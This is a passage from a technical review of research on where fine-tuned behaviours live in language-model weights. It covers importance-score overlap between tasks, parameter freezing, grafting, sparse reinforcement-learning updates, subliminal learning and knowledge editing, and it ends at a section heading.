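The removal score is usually close to |gw|, the size of the gradient times the weight. A new task changes g but not w, so large weights tend to score highly on every task. If weights and gradients are normally distributed and the two tasks' gradients are unrelated, the expected overlap for the top 40 per cent is about 0.43, compared with 0.25 by chance. For the top 1 per cent it is about 0.055, eleven times the chance figure.

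In LoRA-PAR, w is a random starting value. If both kinds of question are scored on the same random adapter, these shared values alone could raise the overlap to about 0.43.

Layers with high gradients have a similar effect. Suppose two tasks each select 1 per cent of a network, and all the selected weights lie in the same twentieth of the network because gradients are largest there. Each task then selects a fifth of that part, and even random choices within it would overlap by 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. The same thing can happen within a layer. If an activation is large for almost any input, the weights it feeds get high scores whatever the task.

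A stricter baseline would shuffle each task's selection within each weight matrix, keeping the number of weights selected but randomising their positions. Overlap well above this baseline would show that the selections match at the level of individual weights, though large weights and activations could still explain the match.

### Overlap between language tasks and between image tasks

Lin, Xue and colleagues compared which 1 per cent of weights had the highest squared gradients on school maths, coding and logic questions. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for an image classifier in *TR-PTS*. Their method also scores weights by squared gradients (the empirical Fisher), gives more trainable weights to layers with many high scores, and then picks the highest-scoring input weights of each neuron. It trains about 0.3 per cent of the model.

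| Tasks compared | Share selected | Reported overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and logic | 1% | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| Maths and coding | 1% | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Coding and logic | 1% | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| Aerial photographs and the viewing angle of toys | Under 1% | 0.38 | Under 0.01 |
| Scene photographs and tissue slides | Under 1% | 0.17 | Under 0.01 |

Lin, Xue and colleagues call their overlaps relatively low and conclude that the tasks rely on partially distinct weights. Luo and colleagues also describe their overlap as low and say it supports choosing weights separately for each task. Neither paper compares its figures with chance. Although large parts of the selections differ, the overlap between the language tasks is more striking. Any two of them share between 44 and 59 per cent of their selected weights, and they overlap 56 to 84 times as much as random selections would.

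The figures for image tasks are harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues do not define their overlap rate. They give a range of 0.28 to 0.32 for a single pair of tasks, which suggests that the rate depends on which task comes first, unlike Jaccard overlap. They attribute the highest overlap, between aerial photographs and toy angles, to the similarity of the two tasks, but their benchmark puts these tasks in different groups. Some of the variation could instead come from which layers contain the top-scoring weights. For scene photographs, most of these weights were in the first block of the network, while for tissue slides they were spread evenly across all twelve.

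The way a score is defined can also make low overlap more likely. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to each of 12 languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. For each neuron they measured how often it was active on text in each language, and kept the 5 per cent of neurons whose activity was concentrated in the fewest languages. This rule excludes neurons that respond equally to all 12 languages, so the selected neurons will be partly separate by design. They still found moderate overlap between related languages, such as Slovak and Slovenian.

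Even these neurons must often be shared between languages. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons of this type, so at most 23,000 can pass the 5 per cent cut-off. The 12 languages' selections add up to about 37,500, so each selected neuron is selected for at least 1.6 languages on average.

Training only the weights attached to a language's neurons worked well. The average score on tasks in the 12 languages rose from 29.6 to 33.0, compared with 29.9 for the same number of random neurons. The score for general English abilities stayed at 63.0, while training random neurons lowered it from 63.1 to 58.8. This is better evidence of specificity than any overlap figure, because it measures the effect on other behaviours. But the language neurons were mostly in the upper layers and the random ones were spread evenly, so the layers may account for some of the difference. The averages also don't show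 whether the overlap between Slovak and Slovenian neurons means that training the Slovak ones harms Slovenian.

By contrast, in grafting experiments on models trained on several tasks at once, the regions for different tasks are nearly disjoint. The two findings are compatible. A high score before training means the model's predictions are sensitive to that weight, and many tasks may depend on the same sensitive weights. Grafting is a search for a small set of trained values that is enough to reproduce the model's performance on one task. If several such sets exist, the search can easily return different ones for different tasks, even when the tasks also share weights that it left out.

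### LoRA-PAR's shared elements

Huang and colleagues plotted each adapter element's score on quick questions against its score on multi-step ones. They describe the two selections as partially disjoint with a notable overlap, and interpret this as evidence of specialised subregions. Each selection contains 40 per cent of the elements, and the random starting values could cause an overlap of 0.43. To support their interpretation, the overlap would have to be clearly below that, and ideally below 0.25.

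They also tested the shared elements directly. In each of the two training stages, they trained all the elements selected only for that stage's questions, together with none, the highest-scoring half, or all of the shared ones. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Shared elements trained in stage 1 | After stage 1 (three runs) | After stage 2: none trained | Half trained | All trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
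| None | 18.1–18.9 | 19.03 | 25.25 | 23.58 |
| Half | 23.7–24.9 | 25.85 | 29.57 | 31.01 |
| All | 27.0–27.8 | 27.75 | 31.92 | 34.37 |

When no shared elements were trained in either stage, accuracy was 18.88 per cent after the first stage and 19.03 after the second. When all of them were trained in both stages, accuracy rose from 27.14 to 34.37 per cent. When the shared elements were trained only in the first stage, accuracy was 27.75 per cent after each stage.

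The shared elements seem to account for most of the improvement. The elements selected only for multi-step questions added 0.15, 2.2 and 0 points in the stage designed for them, which is no clear gain given a standard error of about 1.6 points. If multi-step reasoning had its own subregion, these elements should have produced a clear gain in that stage.

However, leaving out the shared elements also means training fewer elements. Huang and colleagues do not control for this, but their other results suggest how much it could matter. Each kind of question has 24 per cent of the adapter to itself if the overlap is at the chance level, but only 16 per cent if it is 0.43. In their experiment with different cut-offs, the top 12 per cent of elements reached 15.2 per cent accuracy, the top 18 per cent reached 20.6 and the top 26 per cent reached 24.0. An accuracy of 18.5 is about what one would expect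 from the top 16 per cent. So training fewer elements could explain the whole drop in the first stage if the overlap is large, and a good part of it if the overlap is small.

The second stage is harder to explain by the number of elements trained alone. Training half of the shared elements raised the average gain from 0.8 points to 5.6, and adding the other half raised it only to 6.2. If only the number mattered, the two halves should have contributed more equally. But the first half had the higher scores, and elements selected for both kinds of question probably score higher on average than those selected for only one. The result may therefore show that high-scoring elements matter, whether or not both kinds of question share them. Freezing an equal number of unshared elements with equally high scores would test whether the effect comes from the sharing or from the high scores.

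### Sharing, freezing and merging

In LoRA-PAR's best setting, both stages train the overlapping elements, so the second stage could overwrite what the first one learned. Freezing the weights that matter to earlier tasks avoids this.

Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, combine freezing with merging in a method called core parameter isolation. They first fine-tune a separate copy of the model briefly on each task, and define the task's core as the 1 per cent of weights that moved farthest. Tasks whose cores have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.1 go into the same group, as do tasks linked through a third task. They then build a single model by copying each task's core weights from its own fine-tuned copy and blending the remaining weights. Finally, they train this model on one group at a time, freezing the cores of earlier groups.

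On LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy on GSM8K was 48.2 per cent after ordinary training on a mixture of five tasks, 50.1 after training on sensibly chosen groups of tasks in turn, and 53.5 with core parameter isolation. The other three models gained similar amounts. The main comparison doesn't include a run that freezes an equal number of randomly chosen weights, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on which weights are frozen.

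Heavy overlap would interfere with two steps of this method. If a weight belongs to the cores of two tasks, the merged model can hold only one of their values, so copying can't preserve both cores in full. This would affect 59 per cent of each core at the overlap Lin, Xue and colleagues found between maths and logic. The grouping step also assumes that overlaps are small. All three of their language overlaps are far above 0.1, so maths, coding and logic would form one group, and the final round would train on all three tasks without freezing any of their cores. Cores defined by movement may overlap less than selections based on squared gradients, because with the Adam optimiser the distance a weight moves depends less on the size of its gradient.

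The best share of weights to freeze seems to be small. *DPI* (2026) tested core sizes from 0.1 to 10 per cent in a closely related method and got the best results at about 0.5 to 1 per cent. Its baseline scores for LLaMA-2 7B are identical to those of Wang, Liang and Peng, so it is not an independent replication. Lin, Xue and colleagues also got the best results at 1 per cent, and took this as evidence that the knowledge critical to a task is in a very small fraction of the weights.

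That conclusion doesn't follow. The best share to freeze depends on a trade-off between protecting old tasks and learning new ones, so it would be small even if old knowledge were spread widely, as long as freezing more weights slowed learning. In their experiment with a fixed mask, freezing 5 per cent of LLaMA-3-8B instead of 1 per cent lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 59.2 to 56.9. A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the drop, since 95 per cent of the weights were still trainable. More likely, the frozen weights were among those that learn fastest at the learning rate used.

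### Training the weights that other tasks hardly use

Another approach avoids the overlap by training weights to which other tasks are insensitive. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, call their version TaLoS. They want to add or subtract the weight deltas of separately trained tasks without the tasks disturbing one another. For small changes, the effect of a delta on the model's output for some input is approximately

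sum over weights of (change in the weight) × (gradient of the output for that weight)

This sum should be zero for inputs from every other task. Checking this directly requires data from those tasks, which someone training on one task may not have. TaLoS therefore trains only the weights with the lowest Fisher values, on the assumption that a weight with a tiny gradient on one task has a tiny gradient on the others.

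Iurada and colleagues tested the assumption by using one task to find the 10 per cent of weights with the lowest Fisher values, setting those weights to zero, and measuring accuracy on all the tasks. In the larger of two language models, accuracy stayed within 2 per cent of its original value whichever task they used to choose the weights. In the smaller of two image models, it ranged from 85 to 118 per cent of the original. Weights that look unimportant on one task therefore seem fairly safe to remove for others. This doesn't prove that the tasks agree on which weights are least important, since a large model may have many different sets of weights that can be removed without much harm.

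TaLoS trains the weights that selection by high importance would freeze. The two approaches conflict because the highest-scoring weights are partly the same for every task, as the success of Guo and colleagues' selection using general web text suggests. The model's output responds strongly to these weights, which makes training them both efficient and risky.

Low sensitivity alone does not solve the problem either. If the gradients of a weight are small on every task, they are small on the new task too, so the weight has to move farther to achieve anything. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let g be the weight's gradient on the new task and F its Fisher value on an old task that the model has already learned. To lower the new loss by a small amount ε, the weight has to move a distance of about ε/|g|. This raises the old loss by about

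½F × (ε/g)²

The safest weights to train are therefore those with the highest g²/F, which matter much more to the new task than to the old one. Here are three weights, each moved far enough to lower the new loss by 0.01:

| Weight | g on new task | F on old task | Distance moved | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| R | 0.001 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.25 |

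Selecting by the new gradient picks P, and selecting by low sensitivity on the old task picks R. Q is the best choice, but neither rule ranks it first. A move of 10 is far too large for the approximation to hold, but R is clearly a poor choice. If g² and F rose and fell together across the network, all weights would have similar ratios of g² to F, and it would hardly matter which ones were selected.

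Suresh and colleagues use a similar measure. They train a temporary copy of the model on the new task, then divide each weight's importance to past tasks by the sum of its importance to past and new tasks. The penalty for changing a weight rises with this ratio, so it can be weak even for a weight that was important to past tasks. When the model learned six sets of counselling conversations in turn, its scores on earlier sets fell by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 11.9 for ordinary training and 7.3 for a method that penalises changes to important weights without using this ratio. But the final score was 50.5, barely ahead of 50.0 for the best alternative, and results varied by several points with the order of the sets.

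LoKI also trains weights with low scores. Wang, Ping and colleagues estimate how much each row of a layer's output matrix contributes to the model's answers on the general-knowledge test, then train the lowest-scoring rows, taking the same number from every layer. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to call software tools, it scored 58.9 per cent on this task, about the same as a version trained with LoRA (58.3 per cent). Its performance on six general benchmarks fell by 1.2 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for the LoRA version.

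The choice of rows may not be the main reason. In a smaller model, they compared LoKI with versions that trained the same number of rows but ranked them across the whole network:

| Rows trained | General performance lost |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring, equal number per layer (LoKI) | 8.9% |
| Lowest-scoring in the whole network | 30.5% |
| Highest-scoring in the whole network | 39.0% |

Spreading the rows evenly over the layers saved 21.6 points, and choosing low scores instead of high ones saved 8.5. The highest and lowest scores both cluster in a few layers, so ranking rows across the whole network concentrates the damage in those layers. Testing random rows, with the same number in each layer, would show how much the score adds once the rows are evenly spread.

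The lowest-scoring rows also affected performance. Setting the bottom 1 per cent to zero in the larger model reduced its general performance by 11.4 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for the top 1 per cent. If the ranking keeps the sign of the scores, the lowest scores may belong to rows with a strong effect in the opposite direction, and those rows would be a poor place to put new knowledge.

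### A location that changes during training

Apart from TaLoS's underlying theory, these methods all need the selection to stay valid while the model trains, and Lin, Xue and colleagues argue that it does not. Their method, Evolving Parameter Isolation, repeatedly updates which 1 per cent of weights it freezes, using a running average of squared gradients. On LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 55.6 per cent with full fine-tuning, 59.2 with a fixed mask and 61.8 with the updated mask. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points.

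Unlike the fixed mask, the refreshed mask also rescales the scores within each layer, and it scores weights by squared gradients rather than by how far they moved in a trial run. On a combined score for five tasks, the fixed mask reached 7.68. Rescaling alone raised this to 7.82, refreshing alone to 7.83, and both together to 7.98, so refreshing accounts for only about half of the improvement. This share is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a score of 7.71 for what appears to be the same method without rescaling.

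The results also need replication by another group, since Liang and Peng co-wrote both this paper and the one on core parameter isolation. Across the two papers, training on random groups of tasks one after another beat full fine-tuning on GSM8K by 1.2 or 1.3 points in all eight models. That is surprisingly consistent, given that repeated runs of one model differ by about half a point. Neither paper's main comparison includes a run that freezes randomly chosen weights.

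Two selections from one training run can differ about as much as selections for two different tasks. The first and last selections have an overlap of 0.447, only slightly more than the 0.42 between maths and logic. An average of 12 per cent of the mask changed in the lowest eight layers, compared with 41 per cent in the top eight.

Some of this drift comes from training the model on the five tasks one after another. The running average gives gradients from 500 steps ago less than 1 per cent of their original weight, so the mask reflects almost only the new task soon after a switch. Lin, Xue and colleagues found that the mask changed markedly after each switch. Sampling noise must also add to the drift, but they do not report how much two masks computed at the same moment from different data would overlap.

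Yet the recent scores predicted which weights old tasks were sensitive to. Throughout training, the scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.75 with the loss measured on an old task after slightly changing individual weights. This fits the large overlaps between tasks, since a weight that is sensitive on the current task is often sensitive on earlier ones.

A weight can leave the mask even if the behaviour has not moved. Squared gradients shrink as the model learns to predict the right answers, so a weight can drop out because training has already given it a useful value. Releasing it then would let later training overwrite that value. A change in the score could therefore reflect a change in what the model still has to learn, in where it stores what it knows, or in both.

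A selection made before training can't by itself show which weights a behaviour depends on afterwards. Finding that out requires testing the finished model. Reselecting weights during training doesn't remove the need for this test, and in methods that train the selected weights, it spreads the changes over every weight that was ever selected.

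## Which weights carry a behaviour after unrestricted training

Researchers can fine-tune a model without restricting which weights change, then search for the changes that carry the new behaviour. They can test a candidate set of changes by copying only those changes into the original model (grafting).

### Grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights. They fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They then looked for a mask m, with a one for each weight to copy, that made the grafted model perform well:

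grafted weights = original weights + m × weight delta

There are far too many masks to try them all, so the search uses gradient descent:

1. The starting mask typically selects the 0.001 per cent of weights that moved farthest during fine-tuning.
2. Each weight gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1, initially close to 0, that sets how far its mask entry departs from the starting value.
3. For 100 steps, gradient descent adjusts these numbers to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. The original and fine-tuned weights stay fixed.
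4. The final mask selects at most 0.01 per cent of the weights, which is fewer than 8,500.

With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on all 12 tasks that had enough data. Average accuracy fell from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 per cent on sentence-pair tasks.

These figures flatter the method slightly, because the original model can already do part of some tasks. A random graft this small barely changes the original model, so its score shows roughly where fine-tuning started. These are the scores with 0.01 per cent of the weights copied:

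| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Learned mask | Highest Fisher values | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| Topic of news stories | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

On these four tasks, the learned masks recovered between 88 and 101 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning, despite selecting few weights. Copying the weights that had moved farthest worked much less well when only a few were copied, so the distance a weight moves is a poor guide to its importance.

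The Fisher masks, which are based on an importance score computed before training, only partly predict where the useful changes will be. They recovered 90 per cent of the improvement on film reviews, but between 19 and 54 per cent on the other three tasks. Their Jaccard overlap with the learned masks was about 0.1, compared with 0.00005 by chance, so the score picks out far more of the weights that the search selects than chance would, but still misses most of them.

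The search might learn the task instead of locating it, because using labelled examples to choose among tens of millions of changes is itself a kind of training. However, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same answer on 95 per cent of one-sentence examples and 89 per cent of two-sentence ones, so the graft seems to inherit much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Running the same search on the weight changes from an unrelated task would be a stronger check.

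The result also depends on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, no small graft performed well unless they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved. AdamW's more even steps probably spread the skill over many small changes. Since fine-tuning of language models usually relies on AdamW, it may often leave no small region that carries the skill.

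They also tried GPT-2 small, an early generative model. It needed a larger region, 0.05 per cent of the weights. The tasks were again classification, so the experiment did not test open-ended writing.

### A sufficient set need not be the only one

These regions pass the sufficiency test when the other weights keep their original values. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead, even regions containing 90 per cent of the weights failed. The regions fail the containment test because fine-tuning also changed weights outside them. The experiments do not test necessity, since they copy changes into the original model but do not undo them in the fine-tuned one.

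Suppose a model answers correctly whenever some internal sum reaches 1. Fine-tuning makes 20 changes that each add 0.1 to the sum and 980 that each add 0.01. Any ten of the larger changes are enough, so 184,756 different ten-weight masks work. Ten changes chosen at random add only about 0.12, so a random graft almost always fails. But undoing all 20 larger changes in the fine-tuned model still leaves a sum of 9.8, so the behaviour survives. A learned mask can therefore easily beat a random one without being unique or necessary.

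The real models may have had a similar surplus. The fully fine-tuned models were overconfident, and grafting reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.5 to 2.5 points on one-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks. This would be expected if many of the remaining changes only raised the model's confidence in answers it had already reached, though other explanations are possible.

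Panigrahi and colleagues also trained only the weights in each region, starting from the original model. This gave 87.4 per cent accuracy on matching sentences to questions, compared with 84.7 for the grafted model. When both were tested on a different task, judging whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, the grafted model scored 80.1 per cent and the retrained one 66.4. The same weights can hold two solutions that behave differently on new data, so knowing where the weights are is not enough to know what the model has learned there. Successful retraining also doesn't show that the region is special, because Xu and Zhang found that training randomly chosen weights can work well too.

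### Several skills in one model

In a harder test, Panigrahi and colleagues checked whether grafting can separate skills that a model learned together. They fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once and searched for a region for each dataset. Grafting one region mainly improved its own task and a few related ones, and the regions overlapped little. Grafting the regions for a group of tasks together kept around 70 per cent of the group's improvement and again did little for unrelated tasks.

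This is some evidence that the region is specific to sentiment, because it does not also supply the other skills. A full test would undo the changes in the sentiment region of the jointly trained model and check whether the model loses the sentiment skill but keeps the others.

How separate the regions look depends partly on where the search starts. The searches above started from an empty mask. When they all started from the same set of weights, those that had changed most in training, the regions overlapped more, but each still helped mainly its own task and similar ones.

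### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

Grafting looks for a small useful part of a change that covers the whole model, but after reinforcement learning the change itself can look small. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, against 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The paper's definition of reinforcement learning includes some methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO).

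The changed weights were spread across the model, with nearly every weight matrix containing a similar share of them. The changes had almost full rank, so a low-rank LoRA update could not reproduce them exactly.

The share of weights left unchanged depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 10⁻⁵, which can be large relative to a very small weight. When they lowered this tolerance to 10⁻⁸, the unchanged share fell from 96 to 72 per cent in one model and from 81 to 52 per cent in another. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted any difference in the stored values and found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore does leave more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, but the highest early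 figures were partly due to the tolerance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the original model, using a mask to update only the weights that had changed in the first run. With DPO, the average score on five tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for the unrestricted run. With PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on 500 maths problems was 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent, a difference within sampling error.

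They also report that the restricted and unrestricted runs produced nearly identical models, with 94 per cent of weights matching for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME. Most of the matching weights were frozen in the restricted run and hardly changed in the unrestricted one. If the share of weights left trainable was the same as in the corresponding public models, about a third of the trainable weights for DPO and two fifths for PRIME differed between the two runs.

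All the weights matched at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but this is a weak test. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so with Adam a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. Many weights in the original model might therefore match too. The experiment shows that the changed weights are enough to train on, but without a random mask of the same size for comparison, it can't show that they are better than other weights.

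### Changes too small to register

Many of the apparently unchanged weights may have moved by amounts too small for the number format to represent. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is usually lost in rounding. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, where small changes can accumulate, and rounds it to 16 bits whenever the model runs.

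With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its 16-bit value changes, which is 80 times the size of a typical Adam step. After 400 steps in the same direction, it will have moved 0.0004, which is enough to change the 16-bit value. If the steps go up and down at random, the typical net movement is only √400 = 20 steps, or 0.00002, and the rounded weight stays the same. With a learning rate ten times higher, even the random movement would be enough to change it.

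Several measurements support this explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used reinforcement learning to train five models on maths problems. About 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 per cent of the weights' 16-bit values did not change from one step to the next. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), updates to a 30-billion-weight Qwen model changed more than 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit weights and fewer than 1 per cent of the 16-bit ones. These figures are for single updates, so they don't show how many weights have changed by the end of training.

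In the most direct test, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025, *RL's Razor*) repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got models with identical performance but no sparsity in the weight changes. Zhu and colleagues also found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. A model can therefore learn the behaviour without its weight changes being sparse.

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed instead that training makes sparse changes when the data resemble what the model would write anyway. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left about 7 per cent unchanged. Rounding could also explain this difference. If familiar data push a weight in inconsistent directions, its small movements cancel out before they reach the rounding threshold. Some of the compared models were public releases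 trained with different settings, so differences in learning rate may also contribute.

The number format therefore affects whether a trained model passes the containment test. A model stored in 16 bits differs from the original only where a weight's change is large enough to show up in that format. The same training in 32 bits can change nearly every weight and produce equally good results.

Sparsity also seems a poor explanation for why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities, although Mukherjee and colleagues suggested it might be the reason. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on a small image classifier, the shift in the model's output distribution on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the Fisher-weighted distance the weights moved explained 58 per cent.

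### Do the visible changes mark a location?

Rounding hides small changes, but it doesn't determine which weights training pushes consistently. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model, trained on different data and with different reinforcement-learning methods. In one block of layers, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights also formed bands along particular rows and columns of the weight matrices. Zhu and colleagues conclude that changes tend to concentrate in places that depend on the pretrained model, and that rounding makes this pattern more visible.

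Part of the overlap may still come from rounding. Small weights need smaller changes to cross the threshold, and Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes were more common in small weights. Because all five versions started from the same weights, the same small weights could change visibly in each. A fairer baseline would match the random weights by size as well as number.

Even if the preference is real, it does not show which weights carry a behaviour. The five versions learned from different mixtures of maths, code and other tasks, yet changed many of the same weights, so the pattern seems to belong to the model rather than to any one skill. The changed weights also vary when the same training is repeated. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs differing only in random seed shared about 61 per cent of their changed weights, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

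In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some weight matrices so that the rotations cancelled out and the model's outputs stayed the same. After training, the positions of the changed weights in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at the chance level, while the overlap stayed high in the unrotated layers. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights influences where the changes occur. It also means that the position of a change depends on how the weights represent the network, since two networks with the same behaviour can change in different places.

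Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the preferred weights are better to train. They used masks based on "principal" weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, which reinforcement learning tends to leave alone. These are average accuracies on four maths tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps (%) | After 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
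| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The principal weights did worst, but the chosen mask's advantage over random selection is less clear. With 74 per cent of the weights trained, the chosen mask beat the random one by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 after 500. Nearly all of the gap at 500 steps comes from the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems.

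These results are a reason for caution about using removal-based scores in reinforcement learning. The scores tend to be higher for large weights, but visible changes are more common in small ones, and training only the small weights nearly matched training all of them.

### A trait that depends on the prompt

Grafting and counting changed weights both locate a behaviour in a set of weights. Researchers have also linked small sets of units to refusals in larger generative models, but in these models the input can matter as much as the weights. A study of *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data, shows this. For example, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned only on those numbers may start to name cats as its favourite animal.

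In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a variant of grafting to look for the source of the trait in Qwen2.5-7B. The student had LoRA adapters in its attention and feed-forward layers, each of which the researchers could switch on or off at each token. Every conversation began with a default instruction telling the model that it was Qwen. Switching the adapters on only at the "Qwen" tokens recovered most of the trait, and switching them on at all tokens except those almost eliminated it. At the "Qwen" tokens, the effect came mainly from the feed-forward adapters in the first half of the layers.

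The LoRA formula shows how the same weights can matter at one token and not at another. In the simplest case, with rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter adds

α × b × (a · x)

to the layer's output, where a · x measures how closely the input matches a. If a · x is 5 at "Qwen" and 0.1 at other tokens, the adapter has 50 times the effect at "Qwen", although its weights are the same throughout. In the real adapters, which mostly had higher ranks, the strongest single direction was enough to recover most of the trait at ranks below 64.

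The early adapters at the "Qwen" tokens are therefore enough to produce most of the trait. The evidence that they are necessary is weaker because, as Nief and colleagues point out, the adapters elsewhere might interfere with one another, so some subset of them could still produce a strong effect alone. The experiments also measure only the animal preference, so they don't test whether the early adapters are specific to it.

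The researchers also copied activations from the trained student into a model with no adapters and a different instruction. Copying the outputs of the early feed-forward layers recreated the trait at many token positions, not only at "Qwen". The signal can therefore produce the trait from several places in the text, even though the adapters normally create the signal at one.

The strength of the trait depends on the adapter's rank. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion applies to the open models they tested. Earlier researchers also found the effect in OpenAI models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method isn't public.

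Changing the instruction can hide the trait almost completely. One student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, with an instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that instruction, but in only 0.9 per cent under one that identified it as Qwen. A search for the responsible weights using the Qwen instruction would have had almost no behaviour to locate.

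## Does knowing the location help to change or remove what a model knows?

If a method has found the weights that hold a piece of knowledge, changing those weights should alter the knowledge more effectively, and with less damage elsewhere, than changing an equal number of other weights. Researchers have tested this mostly on facts, either by making the model give a different answer (knowledge editing) or by training it until it no longer gives the original one (unlearning). Without the comparison to other weights, a successful edit is weak evidence that the method found the right ones, because the same edit might have worked anywhere.

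### Tracing a fact and then editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model knew and applied causal tracing to each one:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer (0.923 for "Seattle").
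2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the probability collapses (to 0.001).
3. Run the noised prompt again, but at one token copy in the activations that a few neighbouring feed-forward layers produced in the first run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The tracing effect is the fraction recovered:

(restored − noised) / (original − noised)

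A restored probability of 0.462 would give an effect of 0.5. Repeating this at every layer shows where the activations carry the fact.

They then edited each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to a single feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a layer chosen using average tracing results. At that layer, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

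Regressions then predicted each edit's success from the layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. The layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and the two together 94.8 per cent.

These figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship was in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt.

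An edit can succeed far from where tracing locates the fact because each layer adds its output to a running total. If layers 5 to 9 add 3 points to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 15 that adds 10 points to "Paris" can give "Paris" the higher score without changing those layers. Hase and colleagues offer this kind of overriding as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

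One defence of tracing is that it follows information through the activations rather than testing where that information is stored. As Sun and colleagues warned, a layer can carry a fact that earlier weights supplied. Hase and colleagues largely accept this. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, which is where ROME works best on average. Their result therefore undermines the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit, but leaves open whether facts have a location in the weights.

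### Searching for text planted in known neurons

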